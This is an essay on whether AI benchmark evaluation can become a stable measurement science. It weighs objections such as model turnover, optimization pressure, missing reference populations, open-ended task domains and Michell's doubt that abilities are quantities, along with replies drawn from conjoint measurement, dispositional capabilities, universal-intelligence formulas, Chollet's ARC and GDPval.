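# Can AI Evaluation Become a Stable Measurement Science? The Case Against and the Replies

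## What stable measurement of AI would require, and five reasons to doubt it

AI evaluation is the testing of artificial intelligence systems, today mostly large language models, to find out what they can do and how far people can rely on them. Its most common tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers consult them. Lawmakers have begun to use benchmarks too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists them among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk.

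Almost nobody claims that AI testing is already a measurement science, with scores as dependable as thermometer readings. The dispute is about whether it could become one. Some see a young field with bad habits. Others suspect that AI models are the wrong kind of thing to measure this way, because they change too fast, their makers train them toward the tests, and the methods psychologists developed for testing people may not carry over.

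### From tasks to claims

Benchmarking is older than language models. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, trace it to the "common task" method that researchers at IBM and DARPA, the American defence research agency, promoted from the 1980s for speech recognition and machine translation. The method required a public set of training examples, a group of competitors, and a referee who scored every competitor's program on the same task. Researchers could then check their work every hour instead of twice a year.

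A modern benchmark works in much the same way. In an example from Salaudeen and colleagues, a model answers 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and gets 15 right, so it scores 75%. Somebody then interprets the score to mean that the model is proficient at competition algebra, and somebody else, perhaps in a press release, claims that the model reasons about mathematics at a human level. Each step goes further beyond the 15 correct answers. Salaudeen and colleagues think the score reasonably supports the modest claim that the model can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, but gives much weaker support to the claim about human reasoning, which also involves common sense and adaptability.

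The scoring rule matters more than it seems to. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, *Position*, 2025), so a plain average counts law almost six times as heavily as chemistry. No theory of general ability justifies that ratio. Scoring rules can also fail in small mechanical ways. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the grading accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00" as answers to the same question.

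### What a score needs before it means anything

A test's construct is the property it is meant to measure. Mathematical reasoning, for example, is a construct that nobody can observe directly. In their 2026 textbook *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo therefore treat evaluation as inferring a hidden property from observed responses. They add that quite different underlying structures can produce the same responses, so response data alone cannot show what a test measures. The tester needs several kinds of evidence to establish that.

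The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the professional body for educational testing in the United States, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of scores for a given use. On this definition, validity is a property of the interpretation, not of the test itself. The same 75% score can be good evidence about textbook algebra and poor evidence about human-level reasoning, so calling a benchmark "valid" or "invalid" is incomplete without saying for what.

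Reliability is the degree to which a score repeats when someone repeats the measurement. This is a problem with language models because the same question can draw different answers on different runs. But reliability is easier to achieve than validity. A grader can be perfectly reliable while wrongly rejecting the answer "$7.00" every time.

A score of 75% also needs something to be compared with. A tester can compare it with a fixed requirement, as a driving examiner does regardless of how other candidates drove, or with a norm, which is the distribution of scores from a defined group called the reference population. An IQ of 100, for example, means average for people of that age. NCME uses a separate term, "user norms", for figures from whoever happened to take the test, such as a self-selected group. An AI leaderboard is much closer to user norms than to norms, because it shows where a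 model stands among the models that somebody chose to test, and no one has defined a population that those models represent.

### Order, level and construct

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, calls a physical instrument stable if its properties "remain constant in time". In its entry *stability of a measuring instrument*, JCGM suggests quantifying stability by how long a property takes to change by a stated amount, or by how much it changes over a stated period. Stability is therefore a matter of degree, and an instrument that drifts slowly at a known rate can be stable enough for its job.

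An AI test can drift in three respects, two of which are how it ranks models and what its scores mean. Suppose two models score 80% and 70% on a benchmark, and a year later its makers write fresh questions to the same recipe, on which the same models score 68% and 58%. The test has shown rank stability because the models kept their order. It has not shown level stability, which requires a given score to represent the same amount of the measured property at different times and on different versions of the test. Here, 68% now represents what 80% did before. A test with level stability also has rank stability, because models whose scores keep their meaning keep their places, but a test can have rank stability without level stability.

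Construct stability means that a test keeps measuring the same property as models and training methods change. A test can lose it without anyone noticing. If the old questions had leaked into both models' training data, a rerun might give exactly 80% and 70% again, even though the test would now be measuring how well the models remember the questions.

An ordinary thermometer has all three. It shows that a hot bath is warmer than a swimming pool, no matter who reads it. A reading of 37 degrees means the same temperature on an old instrument as on a new one. And the thermometer keeps measuring temperature rather than, say, air pressure. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how thermometers once gave inconsistent readings, which taught their makers the importance of a reliable liquid.

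The usual check on stability in educational testing covers less than this. The tester gives the same group the same test, or an equated one, at a later date and correlates the two sets of scores. If every test-taker's score dropped by exactly 12 points, the correlation would still be perfect. A high correlation between old and new benchmark scores therefore shows that models kept roughly the same order, but does not show whether their scores rose or fell overall.

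How much of this a benchmark needs depends on how people use it. In *Compass and certificate*, the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo separates two uses. As a compass, a benchmark guides progress by showing a team whether this month's model is better than last month's. As a certificate, it justifies trust by helping someone, often outside the company, decide whether a system is ready for release or purchase. A compass has to rank models consistently, but its scores can drift, so a benchmark can be, in Koyejo's phrase, "a bad thermometer and a good compass". A certificate also needs stable scores, because a pass mark of 90% is of little use if 90% means less every year. It also needs evidence that the construct predicts behaviour where people will use the system.

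The consequences of error also depend on how a measurement is used. A developer misled by an evaluation loses a training cycle, while a faulty certificate that lets an unready system through harms users who had no say in the measurement. Regulators, unlike companies, also usually cannot run a private pilot first.

Koyejo argues that critics attack benchmarks as certificates while researchers defend them as compasses, and that each side is right about its own target. This explains much of the disagreement but doesn't answer the objections. Koyejo grants that training aimed at a test can distort its results even when it is used as a compass, and a test that reliably measures the wrong thing is no use as a compass either. Any objection to the construct being measured therefore applies to both uses. The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht is less patient with the whole exercise. In *Benchmarking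 Culture* (2026), he expects customers to do the evaluating through what they pay for, without any leaderboard.

### The five objections

Put at full strength, which is sometimes stronger than the critic named alongside would put them, the objections run as follows.

1. Model turnover. Developers replace, alter or withdraw models so quickly that a paper often describes systems that newer ones have already surpassed, the lag that Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) study in *Frontier Lag*. A science needs objects that last long enough for results about them to add up. AI models do not last that long, so the results never will.

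2. Optimization pressure. Once something depends on a score, people and training processes work to raise it by any route, including routes that leave the underlying ability where it was. Every benchmark that matters must therefore come apart from its construct, which is why Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, call measurement "inherently unstable".

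3. No fixed population. A score gets its meaning from a norm, and a norm needs a population that holds still. The set of AI models changes with every release, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes it as a "very volatile" reference point. So no score can keep its meaning.

4. An unbounded task domain. People can put a general-purpose system to any use they think of, while a benchmark is a finite and particular selection of tasks. No selection can stand for the whole, and so, as Raji and colleagues argue, no benchmark can measure general ability.

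5. Unlike test-takers. Test theory grew up around people, and Sühr and colleagues stress that its instruments hold for the human population on which someone calibrated them. AI models do not belong to that population. Their scores therefore do not carry the meaning that the same scores carry for people, and nothing else is available to give them one.

These reasons threaten different parts of measurement. Without a reference population, the level of a score has no reference point, but a ranking needs no norm and could survive. The unbounded task domain and the difference between models and people threaten the construct, the ability a test is meant to measure. Optimization pressure could damage the level, the ranking and the construct, because a developer who trains harder for the test than its rivals may change the order of the models as well as the level of the scores.

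Turnover differs from the other reasons because it affects how a result can be used later rather than whether the measurement was accurate. Every model could disappear after six months, and every measurement of it could still have been exact. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) distinguishes historical measurement from current inference. A 500-day-old study may remain authoritative about what it examined, while a 20-day-old benchmark result may already mislead if it is worded as a claim about "AI" in general.

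### "Not yet" and "cannot"

It is easier to show that AI testing is not yet a measurement science than that it cannot become one. Weidinger and colleagues write that a proper measurement science would have theories about its targets that yield testable hypotheses, instruments that give consistent results and generalize, and refinement of those instruments over time. They write that the field instead rapidly produces static benchmarks, expecting them to lose most of their use within months. None of this shows that the field cannot become a science. Weidinger and colleagues think it can, and they ask for better institutions and more patient work on the instruments.

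Most of the critics are also in the "not yet" camp. Raji, whose paper raised the objection from unbounded tasks, is joint first author of Weidinger and colleagues' call for an evaluation science, and the "cannot" in that earlier paper applies to benchmarks of general ability, not to tightly scoped tasks such as speech recognition. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop tests designed for AI, which presupposes that such tests are possible. Gasser and colleagues come closest to calling the problem permanent, since they expect every metric to decay under enough pressure, but even they say that measurement remains useful.

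To show that AI evaluation cannot become a stable measurement science, and not only that it has yet to become one, an objection must apply to every possible test design, including those nobody has tried. The same reasoning must not also rule out any field of measurement that plainly works.

The population objection has trouble meeting the requirement about designs because it applies to scores that depend on a norm, but not to tests that compare performance with a fixed standard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) offers an approach that needs no population of test-takers. Such scales may fail for other reasons, but as long as one design avoids the objection, it shows only that stable measurement is difficult.

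The turnover objection is weaker in the comparison with working fields, because those fields already measure things that change quickly. A fever can change within hours, but a temperature reading stays true of the moment the nurse took it. To keep the objection, a critic has to show that AI models are different. One possible difference is that taking a temperature doesn't change the fever, whereas a model's performance can shift because developers have trained it, deliberately or accidentally, on the test questions. Truong and colleagues write that when ability is changing, a single estimate of it is "stale by the time it is reported". They treat tracking a changing ability as an open problem that AI testing shares with the testing of schoolchildren, and they don't conclude that it is insoluble.

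The comparison with working fields will usually be the contested part. A critic can nearly always find some feature that AI has and the other field lacks, but must then show that this feature, more than the youth of AI evaluation, makes measurement unstable. Thermometry is beyond doubt but very different from AI, while school examinations are much more similar but doubted by plenty of people. The later sections check each objection by comparing AI evaluation with computer speed tests, price indices and intelligence tests, which lie somewhere between the two.

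## Philosophical arguments: is an AI capability a quantity?

If one pupil answers 6 out of 10 questions correctly on a maths test and another answers 4, the first has 50% more correct answers, but we would not conclude that the first is 50% better at maths. Charts of AI progress that plot test scores invite this kind of conclusion when readers take a steep stretch of the line to mean that ability grew quickly. The five objections rest on a doubt that psychologists have argued about for more than a century: ability may be ordered from less to more without coming in amounts.

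### Counting answers and measuring ability

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by how much arithmetic is meaningful on them, and Perrier (2025) applies his classification to AI in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*. On an ordinal scale, such as places on a leaderboard, only the order is meaningful. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps mean equal differences but the zero is arbitrary, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so doubling is meaningful, and Perrier's AI examples of this type are training time and energy use. For capability, Perrier's example of an interval scale is a hypothetical score from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties on a single scale.

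As counts of correct answers, raw benchmark scores are on a ratio scale, because zero correct answers is a true zero. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) show in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a score also estimates how often the model will err on further questions from the same source, provided that the model has not seen the test questions and that there are enough of them, drawn independently from that source. This estimate requires no theory of ability, but a claim about mathematical ability needs further assumptions. Suppose two models score 60% and 40%. On a harder set of questions they might score 30% and 5%, and on an easier set 95% and 90%. The first model's score is then 1.5, 6 or about 1.06 times the second's, depending on the questions, although neither model has changed.

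If capability turned out to be merely ordinal, evaluators could still rank models and even hold a pass mark steady, provided the scale had fixed reference points. The Mohs scale of hardness, for example, ranks minerals by which one scratches which. Diamond is 10 and corundum is 9, but the numbers don't measure how much harder diamond is. Quartz was a 7 in the nineteenth century and is a 7 today. Evaluators would have to give up only claims about the size or speed of progress, such as "this release was a bigger jump than the last one".

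### Michell's untested hypothesis

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has raised this objection to mental testing since 1990. *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (Michell, 2008) starts from the difference between order and quantity. If an attribute is ordered, one of any two different levels is greater than the other. If it is a quantity, the difference between two levels is also an amount of that attribute, and such amounts can be added. For example, a 5 cm rod is longer than a 3 cm rod by 2 cm, which is itself a length. The question for mental testing is whether the difference between two people's mathematical abilities is an amount of mathematical ability.

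Michell regards whether an ability is a quantity as a question of fact that test-makers have never tested. They adopted Stevens's definition of measurement as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules", under which almost any scoring procedure counts. Michell calls this pathological because testers accept a hypothesis without evidence and, because of how they define measurement, don't recognize it as a hypothesis. The charge would not apply to researchers who said that they were assuming quantity for now and that somebody must check it later, since that is ordinary science. It extends easily to AI, because anyone who reports that a model's reasoning ability rose twice as much this year as last has assumed that reasoning ability is a quantity.

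Defenders of IRT reply that they do test whether ability is a quantity, by checking whether models that assume it is fit the data. Michell objects that test-makers usually get a good fit by discarding questions that fit badly, and that discarding enough of them can make a test fit any model. He also argues that the distances on an IRT scale depend on random error. IRT assumes that the chance of success rises smoothly as ability exceeds difficulty, and it derives the distances from the shape of that curve. If better testing conditions removed all random error, each person would pass every question up to some difficulty and fail every harder one, so the data would give a perfect order but no distances. Michell compares this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star only through haze and loses them when the haze clears.

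A tester can come close to running that thought experiment with a language model. Language models choose each next word partly at random, and the tester can reduce that randomness to almost nothing, so the answers to a given question nearly stop varying. Whatever remains of the smooth curve must then come from irregularity across questions, with models failing some easy ones and passing some hard ones. It is not obvious why that irregularity should provide a scale for measuring capability.

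The argument so far shows only that nobody knows whether abilities are quantities. Michell went further in papers from 2009 to 2012, arguing that psychological attributes are merely ordinal. The philosopher Cristian Larroulet Philippi gives an example in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* One patient may be more depressed than a second because of suicidal thoughts, while the second may be more depressed than a third because of a vulnerability to anxiety. The two gaps then differ in kind, so it makes no sense to ask which is larger. Similarly, a weak AI model might trail a middling one because it makes arithmetic mistakes, while the middling one trails the best because it cannot plan a long proof.

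Larroulet Philippi doubts that this settles anything, because optimists need not accept Michell's description of the attribute. Related arguments also rule out too much. Some critics required that a thing's degree of an attribute be built up from the degrees of its parts, which would disqualify temperature, since half a cup of tea is as hot as the whole cup. Requiring every degree of an attribute to have the same underlying cause would exclude biological fitness, which can come from long legs in one animal and sharp sight in another.

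### A test with three models and three levels

Michell's question can be tested. The classic way to show that something is a quantity is to combine it physically, as when we lay two rods end to end and their lengths add. Abilities can't be combined this way, but in 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey proved that when two factors jointly produce an outcome, a pattern of orderings can also show that something is a quantity. This method is called conjoint measurement.

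In this example, the two factors are the model and question difficulty, and the outcome is the success rate. The figures below are invented, and model A has three versions.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, version 1 | 95% | 90% | 70% |
| Model A, version 2 | 95% | 90% | 55% |
| Model A, version 3 | 95% | 90% | 45% |
| Model B | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| Model C | 60% | 40% | 20% |

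In every version, A does better on medium questions (90%) than B does on easy ones (85%), so A's lead over B is larger than the difference in difficulty between easy and medium questions. B does better on hard questions (50%) than C does on medium ones (40%), so B's lead over C is larger than the difference in difficulty between medium and hard questions. If these differences are amounts that add, A's lead over C must be larger than the difference in difficulty between easy and hard questions, and A should do better on hard questions than C does on easy ones. Measurement theorists call this condition double cancellation.

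Version 1 meets the condition, by 70% to 60%, and an additive scale fits the table. If A has 4 points of ability, B 2.5 and C none, and easy questions have 3.2 points of easiness, medium ones 2 and hard ones none, then the nine sums of ability and easiness fall in the same order as the nine success rates. Other numbers would also work, but more models and difficulty levels would narrow the choice.

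Version 2 fails the condition, by 55% to 60%. No assignment of points can reproduce its results, because the first two comparisons determine what the third must be. A still beats B, and B still beats C, at every level of difficulty, so the ranking holds, but the distances between them have no basis. In version 3 the ranking fails too, because B beats A on hard questions. Perrier warns that real systems may also be strong on some tasks and weak on others, so that they cannot be placed in a single order from worse to better.

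Michell adds that only some comparisons provide evidence about whether an ability is a quantity. When the stronger model also has the easier questions, order alone predicts that it will do better. The informative comparisons are between a stronger model on harder questions and a weaker model on easier ones. Larger tables add further conditions of the same type, without limit. Sampling noise makes these conditions hard to test in practice. With 100 questions in each cell, the gap between 55% and 60% has a standard error of about 7 points, and bringing that below 2 takes more than 1,200 questions per cell. Even a clear failure could mean either that the ability is merely ordinal or that the tester sorted the questions badly.

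The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing Michell's work, writes that this mathematics turned a metaphysical dispute into a scientific one, and that psychologists conspicuously failed to use it. AI testers could use it much more easily, since they can ask a model thousands of questions. Perrier recommends conjoint measurement for AI, for instance to construct scales for performance and efficiency together.

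### Capabilities as dispositions

Michell considers even a passed test weaker evidence than a theory of what makes one question demand twice the ability of another. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) want something close to this for AI in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*. They first argue that a capability is a disposition, like the fragility of a wine glass. A glass in a cupboard is fragile even though it is not breaking, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. Likewise, a model's mathematical capability concerns what it would do with problems of varying difficulty, including ones that nobody has set it.

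They write the thing to be measured as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v, such as a correct answer, given the features π of the situation that affect it and the properties θ of the system itself. The tester holds the system fixed, varies π and records how the probability changes.

Measuring a disposition takes three stages. In their arithmetic example, the tester first proposes which features of a problem cause success or failure, perhaps the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. The tester then defines and measures those features without looking at how any model performs, since otherwise "difficult" just means "what models get wrong". Finally, the tester varies the features systematically and maps the success rate against them as a curve or surface. The success rate may drop sharply at a certain number of steps or fall gradually as the numbers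 grow longer.

Benchmark averages skip all three, according to Voudouris and colleagues. In their example, nobody understands thermal expansion, and you try to measure the temperature of a cup of tea with eight indicators: some tubes of unknown liquids with one mark on each, a piece of chocolate, your hand and a friend's hand. You dip each in the tea and note whether the liquid passed its mark, the chocolate melted or the hand flinched. Five of the eight respond, so you report the temperature as 62.5%. Hotter tea gives a higher number, but the number depends on which indicators you happened to have, and it gives no way to extend the scale to anything hotter. Voudouris and colleagues argue that a score of 62.5% on a collection of competition problems has the same defects, and they extend the complaint to IRT where testers infer difficulty from failures alone.

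A tester must also settle whether the result describes the bare model or a product with filters and search tools around it. The two differ, just as a glass packed in a protective box is still fragile though the box and glass together are not.

They still call the research programme tractable and regard its requirements as familiar in every mature measurement field. Their proposal also partly answers Michell's objection. A finding such as "succeeds nine times in ten on sums of up to six steps" uses a unit that anyone can count, and it will mean the same in ten years, whatever other models exist by then. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. But the approach does not give a ratio scale of ability, because a model that manages twelve steps need not be twice as able as one that manages six. The quantity is a property of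 the task, and the model is measured by the curve, or by a threshold read off it.

The harder problem is finding the right features. Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows which features make mathematical problems hard for language models, let alone which drive success at cyberattacks or deception. It is much less clear what to count in a legal brief than in arithmetic, where one can easily count steps and digits.

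### Trendler and the control of conditions

The German writer Günter Trendler thinks the search for such laws is hopeless, at least for people. In a 2009 article on the "revolution that cannot happen", he argued that physicists discovered their quantities through experimental control. Georg Ohm could find the law relating current and resistance because he could build an apparatus, keep disturbances out and restore the same conditions until the needle gave the same reading. Trendler thinks psychologists cannot do this with a mind, because they cannot isolate one mental attribute, hold the rest constant and return the person to the same state. Without that control, he argues, they cannot establish the laws on which measurement depends.

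Some of this does not apply to AI models. A tester with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, can restore exactly the same state as often as needed. Unlike a human subject, the restored model is not tired and does not remember the last question, and the tester can give many variants of a problem to identical copies at once. An outsider who can use a model only through a company's website cannot hold it fixed in this way.

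The part about isolation is stronger. Nobody can raise a model's mathematical ability without changing its reading comprehension. Changing one feature of a task also tends to change others. A sum with more steps is also a longer text, so a drop in success might come from the extra steps or the extra length. Experimenters can separate such causes by testing enough variants, such as short problems padded with irrelevant words, so doing so is difficult rather than impossible.

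Trendler's argument faces objections even in psychology. Markus and Borsboom (2012), in *The Cat Came Back*, object that it confuses what must be true for measurement with what somebody must know. An attribute could have quantitative structure, and a test could track it, before anyone had proved either. They add that the argument would rule out qualitative claims about psychology as well as measurement, so a critic who accepted it could no longer say that one person is shyer than another. A reader makes a similar point about physics in the comments on the statistician Andrew Gelman's 2019 blog post, *Controversies in the Theory of Measurement in Mathematical Psychology*, arguing that Ohm's needles never pointed in exactly the same direction twice either. If measurement required perfect sameness, nothing would be measurable.

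In a later paper, which Gelman's post discusses, Trendler turned against conjoint measurement itself. He argues that orderings are not enough, because the magnitudes of an indirectly measured attribute can be determined only through other quantities already tied to it. This objection fairly applies to the table above, whose columns are labelled only "easy", "medium" and "hard". Countable features such as steps and digits are the kind of quantitative indicators he calls for, provided that they do govern success.

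### How temperature became a quantity

Larroulet Philippi recalls that medieval followers of Aristotle raised the same objection to treating heat as a quantity. They argued that two lengths put together make a greater length, but two warm bodies put together do not make a greater heat, so each intensity of heat must be a quality of its own. Several centuries of work on instruments, which the philosopher Hasok Chang reconstructs in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), overturned this view.

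Early thermometer makers faced a circular problem, because checking that mercury expands evenly as it warms requires knowing the temperature, which requires a thermometer. On Chang's account, they escaped by improving the scale and the theory together before either was secure. No single experiment showed that temperature has quantitative structure. Investigators proposed relations between temperature and other quantities, shielded their instruments from changes in air pressure and differences between flasks, and used the readings to make predictions, which were approximately right. Voudouris and colleagues see a lesson for AI in this history. The first theories of heat were wrong, but researchers could still make progress because they had stated their assumptions openly enough to correct them.

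This history shows that one need not prove an attribute quantitative before starting to measure it, but not that capability will also turn out to be a quantity. Michell replies that temperature did turn out to be one, but "it does not follow that all concepts admitting degrees are quantitative". Thermometry also had advantages that AI lacks, since water freezes and boils at nearly the same points for everyone and is not trained to produce a particular reading. Larroulet Philippi accordingly allows optimists to hope but places a heavy burden of proof on them. To meet it in AI, somebody would have to draw up a scale of task demands, in steps, digits or some unit not yet devised, and use it to predict how future models will do on new questions.

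## The argument from open-ended generality

Even if someone built such a scale for each of dozens of skills, including arithmetic and legal drafting, people would still want to know which model is more capable overall. To answer that from the scales, someone would have to decide which skills count and how much. The argument from open-ended generality is that nobody can make this decision properly for a system that people may use for anything.

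### The museum of everything

Raji and colleagues take their title from a 1974 Sesame Street picture book, in which the puppet Grover visits a museum that promises to hold everything in the whole wide world. He walks through separate rooms for things you find on a wall, things that can tickle you, and carrots. Finally, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

They argue that researchers treat a few influential benchmarks, such as the photograph collection ImageNet and the language test GLUE, as milestones on the way to general visual or linguistic ability. But the people who built these benchmarks chose tasks because they were available and easy to score, not because a theory of vision or language understanding called for them. Raji and colleagues call such tasks "samples of convenience". The data also come from particular people and places, and the benchmark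 leaves out that context, so the collection seems neutral. Researchers then organize their work around raising the score and hardly count other results as progress.

On this argument, adding tasks to a benchmark does not make it a test of general ability, because any finite set of tasks leaves others out. To learn how a system behaves beyond tightly scoped tasks, Raji and colleagues suggest other methods, such as audits and error analysis.

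### Sampling an endless population

A finite test can stand for an infinite domain, contrary to what the museum story suggests. An engineer can estimate the share of faulty bulbs from a production line to within about 3 percentage points by testing 1,000 picked at random. The precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population, so the estimate would be no worse if the line ran forever. If a tester could draw 1,000 tasks at random from all tasks, they could estimate a model's overall success rate just as precisely.

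The engineer has a sampling frame, a list or procedure that gives every member of the population a known chance of selection, and the AI tester does not. No sampling frame exists for "all tasks", and it is hard to see how anyone would begin to build one, because nothing settles where one task stops and the next begins. Writing an email could count as one task or as a different task for each recipient. A plain average gives more weight to whatever work the catalogue divides most finely, much as MMLU's gives more weight to law than to chemistry. So the part of Raji and colleagues' argument that still holds is the complaint about arbitrary selection, which would apply even if the number of tasks were finite.

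### How weights pick the winner

Here are invented scores for two models on three kinds of task.

| | Coding | Legal drafting | Planning | Equal weights | Weights of 60, 20 and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 72 |
| Model B | 60 | 70 | 55 | 61.7 | 61 |

Model B leads if the three kinds count equally, at about 33% each, and model A leads comfortably if coding counts for 60%. But A overtakes B once coding counts for about 37%, if the other two kinds split the rest equally. I doubt anyone could defend 33% over 37% as the true share of coding in general ability.

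A third model that scored 95, 75 and 60 would beat both under any weights, so this objection doesn't affect the ranking of a model that improves on its predecessor at everything. It affects the level of the score more, since A's overall result can be anything from 40 to 90 depending on the weights. A tester who kept to one set of weights would still get stable rankings and levels, but could not say why that particular average deserves the name "general ability", so the objection applies to the construct.

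### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious attempt to find weights that nobody has to choose is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They surveyed definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they took "wide range" to mean every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all such environments μ

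π is the agent, the person or program under test. An environment μ is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as chess or a game of guessing coin tosses. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

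The weights must be unequal, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58. The results look sensible for simple cases. For example, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which carries little weight.

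*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects, with good reason, the appeal to Occam's razor. Preferring simple explanations when guessing the next number does not justify caring more about simple worlds. Any realistic description of preparing a tax return is long, so the formula gives that task almost no weight.

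The formula also cannot be used directly as a test, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that this is not straightforward.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, which is fixed by an idealized computer called the reference machine. A translator of fixed length exists between any two such machines, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant. But a constant of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that a new reference machine can change the order of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

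Eight years later Hutter helped to show how large it can be. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition gets the highest possible score on the reference machine for which somebody designs it. Their proof goes roughly like this:

1. Note the first move that AIXI makes.
2. Describe an environment that pays nothing forever after that move, and the full reward forever after any other.
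3. Choose a reference machine on which this environment has so short a description that it carries 99.9% of the total weight.

On the new machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. A similar construction can give any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, a score close to the maximum. If agents have a fixed lifetime, some machine gives them all the same score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

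They also call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and the theorem does not show that two sensible machines would disagree much about real systems. But nobody has a good definition of "sensible". In 2010 Markus Müller tried weighting machines by how easily they simulate one another and found that the calculation has no solution. Accepting only machines with a short translation to some trusted machine leaves open which machine to trust. So mathematicians have not found weights that anyone is bound to accept, though this does not prove that they never will. Even an arbitrary machine would give an order that never changed, once the machine was fixed.

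### Chollet's alternative

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that the search for an absolute scale of intelligence is a mistake. He relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, which holds that any two problem-solving procedures do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight, so a genius would do no better than a random guesser. Intelligence therefore has to be defined relative to a range of tasks, and Chollet picks the tasks that matter to humans because that is the only range we can currently assess.

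He also thinks most tests measure the wrong thing within that scope. Developers can buy skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat top players after training on 45,000 years' worth of play, but within days of its public release players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet would instead measure how efficiently a system turns what it has into new skill. Schematically, each task in the scope contributes

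value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average of these contributions. Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in practice. Generalization difficulty is high when the practice leaves much of the solution still to be worked out. If two systems start with no relevant knowledge and reach the same skill on the same task, and one needs a tenth of the experience, it earns ten times the score (taking the difficulty to be the same for both).

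This does not get rid of the weights, since Chollet says outright that the value placed on each task is subjective. His other quantities are again lengths of shortest programs, so a tester cannot compute them exactly, and they depend somewhat on the reference machine. His approach still helps, because a tester who wants to know how well a system learns needs tasks that are new to it, not a catalogue of everything it might ever do.

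Chollet built a set of visual puzzles, ARC, on this idea. Its latest successor, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces program lengths with a count of the moves a system needs to solve an unfamiliar game-like environment on first contact, compared with the number people need. Moves, like the steps in a sum, are a unit that keeps its meaning. It is less clear whether counting them measures general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so tightly to one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class. I think this is right, and it is the museum objection again, since somebody still chose the puzzles.

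### A frame by convention

Even if no frame is correct, testers can agree on a useful one. *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, takes its frame from economic statistics. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, the researchers chose the occupations with the largest total wages, keeping only those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. This gave 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, based on their own work. A task takes an expert seven hours on average and ends in a product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

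Experts from the same occupation rank a professional's work against a model's without being told which is which, and each comparison takes over an hour. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, the best model of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. That figure dates from October 2025, and both companies have replaced their models several times since, so it doesn't show how models perform at the end of 2026. Pairs of experts agreed on the verdict 71% of the time.

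The frame shows what the score leaves out. Patwardhan and colleagues list manual work, tasks that depend on tacit knowledge or proprietary software, and anything that requires talking to other people. The tasks are also fully specified, whereas real work often begins with finding out what the client wants, and models did worse when the testers gave them less context. Each occupation has the same number of tasks, so a small occupation counts as much as a large one. The experts also wrote tasks to cover the main activities in O*NET, a government database of occupations, rather than drawing them at random, so the engineer's 3-point margin does not apply.

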